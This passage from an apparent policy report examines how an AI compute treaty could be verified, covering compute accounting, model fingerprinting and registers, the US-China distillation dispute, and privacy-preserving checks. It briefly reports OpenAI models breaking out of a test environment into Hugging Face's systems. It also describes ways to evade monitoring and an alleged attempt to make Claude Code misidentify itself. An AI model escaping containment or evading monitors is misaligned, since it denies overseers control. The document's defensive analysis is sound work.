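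Re-running a declared job can't reveal a second, secret job on the same chips, so the third layer includes sensors. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% efficiency do about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the declared work accounts for only 7 × 10²⁴, the power readings should show that chips were idle for part of the month. But a 10% error in the estimate from those readings is about 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to hide the largest run the draft treaty allows. A developer could also claim that its declared training was less efficient than it really was, and use the spare compute for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should draw.

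The last three layers need little new technology and could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until much more research is done.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after rating 20 hardware-level tools on a four-step scale from deployable now to speculative. Ansari considers cloud companies' records, workload classification in cooperative settings and coarse power monitoring deployable now, although no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Know-your-customer rules are rated "near-term", mainly because providers would have to coordinate.

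The tools a treaty most needs are the least mature. They include meters inside chips that count FLOP, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into the hardware. The H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory use and power, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheater. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. By then, chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries, which would make a common standard harder to impose.

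These ratings come from published literature, so they could miss classified or unpublished work. Ansari also argues that states don't need perfect hardware as long as tampering leaves visible traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use for their seals.

National oversight could begin with existing tools, since most developers have little reason to fake their power readings. A treaty between rivals would at first have to rely on inspectors on site, as the draft does.

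The draft also requires these tools to work at a scale few people have designed them for. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Article IV would cover jobs that 16 chips can finish in a week, and there would be vastly more of these jobs to check.

### Distributed training and falling compute needs

Developers can train one model across several data centres, and better algorithms let them train an equally capable model with less compute. Both make large training runs harder to detect.

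Egan and Heim answered in 2023 that developers prefer one big cluster because the chips have to exchange data quickly. But a developer that wants to avoid a report may accept a slower run. For rented chips, the matching service is a better answer because it adds up chip-hours wherever they are. Splitting a run across ten providers doesn't change the total as long as all ten file records under the right parent.

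Data sharing won't work for small groups of privately owned chips that no one monitors. One group of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft treaty's limit, but ten such groups linked over the internet would need about ten weeks if the slow connections didn't reduce their speed, or 20 weeks if the connections halved it. The draft treats linked groups as one cluster, which makes this illegal but doesn't help anyone detect it. Its limit on memory is meant to stop a cheater from using slow chips with large memories to train big models at many small sites.

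Falling compute needs are the more serious problem for any fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given model falls by two-thirds a year, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP needed in the three-country example drops to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year. The developer could then do all its training with one provider without passing any warning level.

Egan and Heim reply that governments should review the threshold regularly. The draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, to slow the trend itself.

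Some researchers want to raise thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, with periodic reviews. Compute for the leading models has doubled about every six months, so a growing number of developers pass any fixed threshold. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to oversee the few most advanced developers, because the threshold can rise with their compute use. A treaty that has to keep lowering its limit would instead need reports from a growing number of ordinary customers.

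## Giving AI models an identity that other countries can check

Records of rented compute can lead investigators to a large training run. But people harmed by an AI model often don't know who developed it, and they have to identify the model before they can get help from the developer or its government.

The simplest way to identify a model is to train it to give its name and version when someone types "Who are you?", as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But whoever runs the model can usually change the answer with a line of instructions, so this method is useful only when nobody has a reason to lie. Stronger identifiers need more access to the model or make more mistakes.

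### What each identifier proves

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. With a good hash function, nobody can find two different files that give the same code. An investigator who has a copy of the weights can compute its hash and look it up in a register, and a match proves that the copy is identical to the registered file. But changing a single weight produces a completely different code, so any fine-tuning or compression defeats the check.

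A digital signature ties the file to a developer. The developer signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly this file. Signatures can show that a download is genuine, but they don't help against someone who alters the weights and removes the signature.

Both checks require the file, but an investigator can often use only a website that returns the model's answers. In principle, the chip could prove which weights it is running, because Nvidia's H100 can isolate a job and sign a statement about it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) estimates that this kind of proof is two to three years away. The underlying technology is already on sale, but none of the four large providers in the study offers such proof with its models' answers. Ansari also found no method that would be adequate against a technically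 strong state running the model itself.

Developers can also hide a watermark in a model's weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that current watermarks can become undetectable after the model is fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models. Some designs resist removal fairly well but still fail against distillation or a combination of changes.

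Anyone who can send prompts to a model can take its behavioural fingerprint. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to write a random sequence using two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each model deviates from randomness in a different way. The method reduces every sequence to 57 statistics and compares them with those of known models.

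Richardeau and colleagues tested this on 237 versions of 25 models. The versions differed in their hidden instructions, compression, randomness setting or safety training. The method identified the exact version 77% of the time from 32 answers and 83% of the time from 64. It got the underlying model wrong only about 1% of the time, so nearly all its mistakes came from confusing one version of a model with another.

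An older fingerprint, LLMmap, scored at most 33% on the same task. It is meant to recognise a model despite such changes, and it usually identifies a version with its safety training removed as the original. This helps someone looking for the original developer, but it would mislead a regulator who needs to know whether anyone has tested the modified version. A shared register would need both kinds of fingerprint.

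The last method infers a model's lineage from its weights. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights much closer to its parent's than to those of a model trained separately, so statistical tests can show whether two models are related. Casper and colleagues say that comparing two models takes little compute. But existing methods don't handle merged models, and distillation into a different design remains neglected.

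| Identifier | What a match proves | What the checker needs | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | What the operator calls the model | Access to the service | Any change, if the operator keeps the name |
| Hash | The files are identical | The weights | No change at all |
| Signature | The key's holder approved this file | The weights and a trusted public key | No change at all |
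| Weight watermark | The model carries a developer's mark | The weights, or a secret prompt | Some fine-tuning and compression; merging and distillation often remove it |
| Behavioural fingerprint | The answers resemble a known model's | Ability to send prompts | Often fine-tuning and compression; merging and distillation are much less certain |
| Lineage test | One model probably descends from another | Both sets of weights | Fine-tuning; not reliably merging or distillation |

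### Searching 100,000 models

Suppose a worldwide register holds 100,000 models, and a test wrongly matches an unknown model to an unrelated one 0.1% of the time. That error rate sounds excellent, but one search would give:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false matches

Even if the test also found the right model, investigators would have 101 candidates and no way to tell which one was correct. To reduce false matches to one in every hundred searches, the test could produce only one in every ten million comparisons.

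Researchers would struggle even to show that a test was that good. By the rule of thumb that sets the sample size for missing chips, they would need about 30 million independent comparisons without an error. The 237 versions in the FLIPS study make only about 28,000 pairs.

Unregistered models cause a different problem, because the search should return nothing for them. When Richardeau and colleagues left about 10% of the versions out of their reference set, the method recognised 41% of the missing ones as new, and only 23% of its "new" labels were correct. At those rates, if 96 of 1,000 models were unregistered, the method would label about 172 as new and be right about 39 of them. It would match the other 57 unregistered models to registered ones, and someone could be accused as a result.

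Searching in stages keeps the number of false matches manageable. The register would first look for an identical hash. If there was none, a fingerprint could produce a shortlist of, say, 50 models, and investigators who had the weights could run a lineage test on those. With a false-match rate of 0.1% per comparison, testing 50 models would produce a false match in about one search in 20. The service should therefore return a shortlist with probabilities, and nobody should treat the top entry as proof.

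### A query from Canada

In the fraud case from the beginning, a Brazilian company hosts a German firm's altered version of a Chinese model, and a customer uses it to defraud a Canadian bank. The Canadian police know only the web address and the messages the bank received.

1. **Preserve.** Canada asks Brazil to order the host to keep its logs and the model file. This has to happen quickly. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google for 60 or 90, and a small host may keep none.
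2. **Test.** The messages are little help, because FLIPS needs the model's answers to its own prompts. The shared service sends Canada a set of test prompts. Canada puts them to the Brazilian website and returns the answers, and the service replies with a shortlist made up mostly of relatives of the Chinese model.
3. **Compare.** Brazil obtains the weights under its own law and computes the hash. If the German firm registered its release and the host changed nothing, there is an exact match. Otherwise Brazil runs lineage tests against the shortlist.
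4. **Ask.** The service forwards the case to the German authority, and to the Chinese one as home of the parent model. Each checks with its developer and replies "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", with its reasons.
5. **Act.** Canada learns the developer's name, the version and any known faults. Germany can make the firm warn its other customers.

The answer would identify the model but not the fraudster. If anyone has the fraudster's name, it is in the Brazilian host's customer records. The model would also be much harder to trace if the German firm never registered. The lineage test would then lead to the Chinese developer, which may know nothing about the changes, and Brazil would have to ask the host where it got the file.

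For such a query to work, each entry in the register would need these fields:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Permanent model number and version | Lets every state refer to the same model |
| Developer's legal name, company identifier and home authority | Shows where to send the question |
| Hash, signature and public key for each released file | Finds exact copies |
| Release date and time of registration | Rules out later models and helps settle rival claims |
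| Parent models, including those merged or distilled | Leads from an altered model to its source |
| Reference answers to test prompts | Finds models on remote servers |
| Known faults, fixes and withdrawals | Tells the affected country what to do next |

The reference answers would be the largest part of the registry. Richardeau and colleagues used about 300 for each version, so 100,000 models would need about 30 million, and developers would have to supply more after each update. The registrar would also have to change the prompts regularly and keep them secret, since an operator who recognised a test could send it to a different model. Richardeau and colleagues compare their fingerprints to licence plates, which still identify most cars even though people can forge them.

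Several parties would need new legal duties:

- Developers would register each release, including substantial modifications of other people's models, and report changes.
- Hosting companies would record which model file they served and when, and preserve it on request.
- Home authorities would answer within a deadline, perhaps three days for an attack in progress and 30 days for an ordinary case.
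- The requesting state would use the answer only for the case it described.

The duty on hosts would probably do the most good, because it also covers models that nobody registered. It would not cover a criminal who runs a model on privately owned chips.

### Keys and registrars that other states accept

Any country can verify a digital signature, but the signature shows only that someone with a certain private key signed the file. Anyone can create a key and put a famous company's name on it. If a Chinese developer signs its model's weights, Canada needs someone to confirm that the key belongs to that developer. A Chinese certification authority could do this, but Canada would first have to agree to accept its certificates.

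If thirty states made these agreements in pairs, they would need 435 of them (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Alternatively, each state could submit its authority's key to one shared directory, much as many already do for electronic passports. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction can build shared certification authorities or mutual recognition alone.

A state could accept a key without taking a view on whether the model is safe, which should make agreement easier. States would still need a fast way to cancel stolen keys. They would also need trusted timestamps on signatures, so that a thief couldn't backdate a signature to before the theft.

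Another reason fingerprints need a trusted registrar is that a developer can use them to claim somebody else's model. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *FIT-Print*. A developer files its model and fingerprint with a third party, which records the time. If a suspicious model with a similar fingerprint appears later, the third party treats it as a copy. Without time stamps, a copier could register the copy and accuse the original developer.

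Time stamps alone don't prevent false claims. Shao and colleagues built test questions so easy that unrelated models all answered them in the same confident way. A dishonest developer could register those questions early and claim models that other people trained later. In one test with image-recognition models, the attack cut the measured distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the unrelated models looked more alike than the copies did.

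Their remedy is to make each fingerprint encode a signature chosen in advance, which unrelated models are very unlikely to produce by chance. In their tests, this stopped every false claim and still recognised all the real copies. But both the attack and the defence were tested on image classifiers, such as ones that tell dog breeds apart, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

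As a simple precaution, a registrar could also test every new fingerprint on a panel of unrelated models and reject it if any of them match. Governments will care who the registrar is, for the same reasons they would care who runs a chip register.

### What existing registers could contribute

The EU comes closest to having a register of powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* summary, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that they will, and they can argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Under the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must keep a public list of the models that do pose such risk, though it may withhold trade secrets.

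The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It can also evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as Gao reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). But Richardeau and colleagues note that the Office has to show that full access to a model is necessary and proportionate. They expect delays, which is one reason they want fingerprints that work through ordinary prompts.

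Signatories to a voluntary EU code keep documentation on each model for ten years, protect it against unwanted changes and give it to the AI Office on request, according to Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*. The code's documentation form has entries for the model's name, its parent models and evidence of authenticity such as a hash, if one is available. The Canadian query would need these three fields, among others, but the Office has to request the documentation, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect it.

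China registers generative AI services. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The regulator publishes lists of approved services and the companies behind them, and requires apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The number helps identify a model, but only inside China. The measures don't apply to research or to products that the Chinese public can't use.

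California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to publish a report when they release such a model and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law doesn't create a register of models or require a hash.

| | European Union | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Public service that could influence opinion | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP |
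| What the government receives | Notification, and documentation on request | Security assessment and filing | Incident reports, and risk summaries from the largest developers |
| What the public can see | List of models, without trade secrets | List of services and companies | The developer's own report |
| Hash of the weights | Optional, on the code's form | Not on the public list | Not required |
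| Parent models | On the code's form | Sometimes, through the filing number | Not required |

These governments could already match company names, product names and release dates with some manual work. But a Chinese entry may describe an app that uses several models, and dozens of apps may use the same model. A developer may also file through different subsidiaries in Europe and China, so the company identifier proposed for compute records would help here too.

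Compute figures are harder to match across the three systems. A developer that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the EU but would not have to report under SB 53. In China, its obligations would depend only on how it offered the model. No government could match models by fingerprint, because none of the three systems collects fingerprints.

Most modified models are also exempt. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. The German firm in the example would use far less. The threshold spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork, but it also excludes the version investigators would be looking for.

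### Open weights and secret models

A model with published weights is almost impossible to control, but it is easy to register because anyone can compute the hash of a public file. A hosting platform could register models automatically as users upload them. Tracing which models were derived from which is harder to automate. Casper and colleagues estimate that doing this for every model on Hugging Face, the largest such platform, would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and users may upload thousands of new models a day.

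Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for popular open models from ten leading organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. None of the reports mentioned a method for tracing the model after release, though some developers may use one without reporting it.

A register can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. Bengio and colleagues add that open models also circulate on dark-web forums, and that overly broad tracking could become surveillance of legitimate researchers. A register that records files and developers, rather than everyone who downloads a file, avoids much of this danger.

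Models that a company keeps to itself are hard to check because outsiders have neither the weights nor a website to test. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. A member of the European Parliament who led work on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", Gao reports.

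Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. Zhang (2026) argues in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函* that the Act leaves a gap because its definition excludes models used for research and testing before they go on the market. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for AI that a company uses internally. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know a model will pass the threshold, which suggests that the Commission should learn of some models before release. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, nobody could rely on a shared register to include unreleased models.

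Some American states have gone a little further. Zhang notes that California's SB 53 counts the compute used for retraining and that an Illinois law covers development as well as release. But the main disclosure duties in both laws still begin when a company deploys the model.

A developer could register a secret model without revealing it by depositing a time-stamped hash of the weights. If somebody later stole and published the file, the hash would show where it came from. This works badly during training, when the weights change constantly and every saved copy has a different hash. It also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which could see an intruder's actions on its network but not the weights of the model behind them. For that kind of incident, the developer has to keep logs and someone has to have the right to demand them.

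### The distillation dispute

The origin of AI models has already caused a diplomatic dispute. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns that sent millions of questions to models such as Claude and Gemini. According to TechRadar, the State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

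NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, makes a much more specific accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three American agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text), "likely with Chinese government awareness", and reached the American models through resellers and proxies that hid who was asking. They also accuse MiniMax of trying to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into identifying as a MiniMax product, which illustrates why a model's own statement of its name is poor evidence of its identity.

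China replied the next day. Its commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, some of them on Chinese open models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but also offered "constructive and professional" talks. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that its reply addressed none of the allegations about particular companies.

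The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies themselves call it a legitimate technique. They object to distilling restricted models, misrepresenting who the customer is, and breaking terms of use, and the Chinese reply is weak on those points. The American document also leaves some details unexplained. It says that DeepSeek gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the sources. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use.

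A model register would not have settled the argument. A distilled model has its own weights, so its hash and signature don't identify its teacher, and lineage tests generally fail. A fingerprint might show that two models behave alike, but the internet contains a lot of text written by American models, and a model trained on that text can pick up their habits even if its developer never opened an account to use them.

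Records of who sent which requests are better evidence. The agencies say that the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection, the same tactic as splitting a training run among three cloud companies. They recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, and that allied governments take part. Such an exchange could work among American allies fairly soon. China would have no reason to accept its conclusions without examining the records, and the American companies would be reluctant to show Beijing their customers' prompts.

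Both countries could instead require developers to declare which models they distilled, including American companies that used Chinese ones. That would fit Beijing's argument that the practice is normal. But a Chinese company that admitted to using Claude might expect American sanctions. Zhou reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that, as of October 2026, Washington had not put any of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation. In mid-November, though, Hansen was still urging Washington to blacklist them and Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). While that threat remains, the companies with the most distillation to declare probably won't declare it.

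## Protecting secrets and obeying national law when data is shared

Governments, like companies, have secrets to protect. China's armed forces, for example, presumably don't want Washington to know where they keep their chips. Any record detailed enough to show that a state is keeping an agreement can also help that state's enemies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report led by Oxford University researchers, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and describes it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

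### What the records would expose

| Shared data | What a hostile recipient could do | What a leak would add |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of data centres | Plan a strike, sabotage or a cyberattack | Terrorists and criminals get the addresses too |
| Chips at military sites | Estimate how much the armed forces rely on AI | Other adversaries can do the same |
| Cloud customers and their chip-hours | See which companies are preparing large projects | Competitors can copy plans or poach customers |
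| Training code and data | Copy a developer's methods | Every rival developer can copy them |
| Weights | Run the model | Anyone with enough chips can run it, permanently |
| National totals | Judge how far ahead or behind a rival is | Allies and investors learn it as well |

A treaty body can reduce the harm from leaks with guards, encryption and access logs. These measures don't stop a government from misusing records it receives legitimately, and the only protection against that is to send that government less information.

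Scher and colleagues want chips kept at known addresses partly so that other states can disable them if the owner keeps breaking the treaty. Their draft therefore uses exposure to attack to help deter cheating, and better security at the treaty body wouldn't remove that exposure. Model weights pose more of a leak risk, because the technical body could hold copies of models from many monitored training runs, and one theft there could release the work of many developers at once.

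How much a declaration reveals also depends on what the other side already knows. Harack and colleagues point out that a state loses nothing by allowing an inspection if its rival's spies and satellites have already found everything the inspection could reveal. This is nearly true of the largest data centres, since Epoch AI publishes their locations and estimated capacity, but much less true of a small military cluster. National totals can be sensitive too, because a state may have been bluffing about its strength.

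For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest data centres built into movable containers, with equipment inside to monitor what the chips do. The owner could keep the container's location secret, and the register could record which state is responsible for the chips instead of their address. But this would make undeclared chips harder to find. If satellite images showed a cluster at an army base, other states couldn't easily tell whether it was a declared container or a hidden data centre.

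### Who may see what

If India joined the draft treaty and declared 2,000 AI chips at an air force base, China, which has a disputed border with India, would receive the address, because under Article X the technical body "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". India would see sensitive information, including Chinese records, only if the Executive Council invited it to a discussion and decided that it needed the information.

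Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they expect the United States and China to insist on doing their own analysis. The rule also means that neither country has to worry about what the technical body might be hiding. These are good reasons for the two countries to see each other's records, but weaker reasons for them to see everyone else's, and a country in India's position might well decline to join.

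Tiered access would give each recipient only what its task requires. It might look like this:

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | Rounded totals for each country |
| All member states | Totals by chip type, and the results of inspections |
| The two states involved in a shipment | Serial numbers in that shipment |
| Inspectors assigned to a site | Its address and the entries they have to check |
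| States investigating a suspected violation | Records that bear on the case |

India's neighbours would then see its total but not the air force base. Article VII of the draft already does a little of this by allowing lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues worry that different treatment could look unfair. Tiers also give the treaty body more power, because its staff decide which records are relevant to a case. A spy among them could see far more than any member state.

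A stricter rule would give states only answers to questions agreed in advance, such as "Is the chip with this serial number in its authorised country?" But even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. A state allowed to ask whether a site has more than 500,000 chips, then more than 250,000 or 750,000, and so on, can work out the site's exact chip count, up to a million, in 20 questions. The treaty would have to limit the number of questions as well as specify their wording.

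This rule suits routine checks, but investigators often don't know in advance what to ask. In the case of the chips hidden at a smelter, they had to compare satellite images with a distributor's sales records. A workable treaty could use agreed questions for military sites and cloud customers, tiers for most other records, and fuller disclosure once there is evidence of a violation.

Intelligence agencies already restrict access through the third-party rule, which can keep shared information even from the agencies' own oversight bodies. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a model for protecting secrets, but it conflicts with their Article X. If Japan told the United States about a suspicious building, it would probably refuse to let the United States pass the tip to a body that had to give it to China.

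The treaty could instead let the sender attach conditions to each record, stating who may see it, for what purpose and for how long. The technical body could then act on Japan's tip without forwarding it. The United States and China would have to accept that the body sometimes has information they don't.

### Committing to a register without publishing it

A state can prove that it hasn't changed its register without showing the register to anyone. For each entry, it computes a hash, the same kind of short code that identifies model files, and hands over the hashes. If it later reveals an entry, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

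Hashing alone does not protect an entry that outsiders can guess. If each code is the hash of a 12-digit serial number, there are only 10¹² possible inputs. A single graphics card can compute more than 10 billion hashes a second with common hash functions, so a rival could hash every possible serial number in less than two minutes and match the results against the whole register. Real serial numbers often follow a pattern, which makes guessing faster.

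The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the state adds to an entry before hashing it. With a 128-bit salt, the same graphics card would need about 10²¹ years to test a single serial number against a single code. Each entry needs its own salt, which the state must keep secret until it reveals that entry. One published salt for the whole register would be useless, because the rival could add it to every guess.

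For a country with 500,000 chips, the procedure would be:

1. The state writes an entry for each chip with its serial number, type and address, adds a new salt to each entry, and hashes the result.
2. It gives the inspectors 500,000 codes. They learn how many chips it declares and nothing else.
3. The inspectors choose 210 codes at random, enough for a 95% chance of finding a gap if 7,000 chips are missing.
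4. The state reveals those 210 entries and their salts. The inspectors recompute the codes and then visit the chips.

The other 499,790 entries stay secret. Harack and colleagues suggest using several hash functions in parallel, so that a flaw in one wouldn't let a state swap entries afterwards.

The sample still reveals large sites. A data centre with 25,000 of the chips is almost certain to have at least one in the sample, while a site with 500 has a 19% chance. This is reasonable, since satellites can usually find the large sites anyway.

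Duplicate entries are a more serious weakness. A state that has lost 7,000 chips could hide the loss by listing 7,000 of its remaining chips twice. An inspector who drew one of these entries would find a working chip at the right address, and the chance of drawing both copies of any chip is about 1 in 800. A simple search for repeated serial numbers would expose the duplicates in an open register, but in a secret register the search has to work without revealing the entries to anyone.

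States would also argue about when to reveal entries. Harack and colleagues note that the inspected state generally prefers a long delay, because old information is less dangerous to it, while the other side wants to catch violations early. A year's delay might be acceptable for checking ownership records but would be far too long for training runs, which can break the draft treaty's limit within days.

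### Comparing two lists in private

Two countries must compare serial numbers to match export and import records, but neither has to show the other its full list. They can use a technique called private set intersection to find the numbers that both lists contain.

Each country disguises its numbers with a secret key, using a calculation that gives the same result whichever country goes first. For a toy example, suppose the hash of a serial number is 4, Taiwan's secret key is 3 and Malaysia's is 5. Each country raises the number to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder:

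- Taiwan first: 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Malaysia then turns 18 into 3.
- Malaysia first: 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. Taiwan then turns 12 into 3.

Real systems use enormous numbers, so that nobody can work out a key from the disguised values.

Suppose Taiwan has recorded 10,000 chips leaving for Malaysia, and Malaysia has recorded 50,000 chips arriving from all countries. Taiwan disguises the serial numbers of its 10,000 chips and sends them to Malaysia, which disguises them again and returns them in the same order. Malaysia also disguises its own 50,000 serial numbers, shuffles them and sends them to Taiwan, which adds its own disguise. Taiwan then compares the two lists, each now disguised by both countries, and looks for matching codes. If it finds 9,600 matches, it knows which 400 of its chips Malaysia never recorded. It learns nothing about Malaysia's other 40,400 imports except how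 many there are.

Taiwan could cheat by adding guessed serial numbers to its list to find out whether other suppliers' chips had reached Malaysia. The treaty could limit the length of the list to the number of chips in the export declaration. It would be better for the factory to give every chip a long random number as well as its serial number, which would make guessing impractical.

This method works for exact matches and needs no trusted third party, so customs offices could probably start using it long before a treaty. Electricity records are harder to compare. Harack and colleagues call for further research on how to check a state's account of its power grid against a rival's intelligence about it without either side learning what the other knows.

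### A data centre that both sides have vetted

Inspectors who check a training run by re-running part of it need the code, the data and copies of the weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some situations this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They propose re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust and that reports only whether the run was declared correctly.

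In Harack and colleagues' detailed version of this idea, a neutral country or an international institution would run the data centre, and both sides would inspect its hardware and monitor it continuously. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory on its own, in case someone attacked the building. Having several such centres in different countries would prevent any one host from using the threat of a shutdown as leverage.

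Baker and colleagues divide control differently. The inspecting side would supply, guard and operate the chips, because it has to trust the result. The inspected side would supervise how the chips are used and search people leaving. It might also put a metal cage around the equipment to block radio signals.

If the United States wanted to check work in a Chinese data centre, the process could run as follows:

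1. While the work is under way, equipment in the data centre hashes the code, data and results, and sends only the hashes to the American side.
2. Later, the Americans choose some of the hashes at random.
3. China sends the matching data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. The centre recomputes the hashes to confirm that China hasn't altered anything.
4. A program that both sides have reviewed repeats the work and checks it against the treaty's rules. The Americans can add secret test questions for a model, which China can't read.
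5. The centre tells both sides whether the work complied, and then erases the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for a device that could do the first step. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hashes all the data that passes through them. An optical splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of the light signal going to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that it carries only hashes. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites spare fields in their headers, since both could otherwise carry hidden results or stolen secrets. Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other.

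If the owner misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But the owner would have to store all the original traffic for as long as the agreement requires. The device makes it hard to send the results of a secret job out over the network, but it can't stop the job from running, and guards would still have to stop people from physically carrying the results out.

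Because the test questions in the fourth step are secret, China might suspect that a supposed safety test was really meant to find military secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest that other programs, open to both sides, could check what the hidden tests are for, but they don't know whether this would work in general.

Harack and colleagues also consider letting human experts examine the data when a program can't settle a dispute. Nobody can wipe a person's memory, so the experts might have to live in isolation for years in the most sensitive cases. They would answer each question only with yes or no, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside the building. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations but might reserve it for a dispute that threatened to end an important treaty.

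They think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would probably take one to three years of intense effort. The H100 and other recent chips already support confidential computing. Zero-knowledge proofs, a purely mathematical alternative, still need far too much computation to use at scale.

But the same report acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a neutral data centre can be built securely. Some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and they are harder to solve because two rivals need to monitor the building. The estimate of one to three years therefore seems to depend on solving problems that may be insoluble. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues made progress on recording the evidence, but their design did not cover the neutral centre. Until such a centre exists, states would have to accept that on-site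 inspectors see some secrets.

### Laws that stand in the way

Even a well-protected data transfer can be illegal. Most of the relevant laws allow exceptions for treaties or authorised disclosures, so governments could remove these legal barriers, but they would have to write each exception.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about people, including the names of directors and beneficial owners and personal details in prompts and training data. It wouldn't normally apply to a company's chip serial numbers. Scher and colleagues expect training data to include health and banking records, so their draft calls for supervised access, logs and protection against copying.

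Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an order from a foreign authority isn't enough to make a European company send personal data abroad. The regulation does allow transfers under a binding agreement between public authorities if people keep enforceable rights over their data. A treaty would therefore need to limit what recipients may do with the data, set a date for deleting it and let people challenge errors.

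A 2025 US Justice Department rule also restricts sending bulk sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. It exempts transfers that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises, so a treaty could authorise the data sharing directly.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency. A separate law applies the same rule to personal information. Exporting "important data" also requires a security assessment by the internet regulator. Rules from March 2024 let companies assume their data isn't important unless the authorities have told them it is or publicly designated it as important, but a list of the country's AI clusters would be an obvious candidate for designation.

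Both laws allow for treaties that China has joined. The simplest treaty clause would name a Chinese agency to collect the records and approve their transfer to the technical body in advance. That agency could also remove whatever it didn't want others to see, so the technical body would still need to compare the agency's filings with foreign export records and inspection results.

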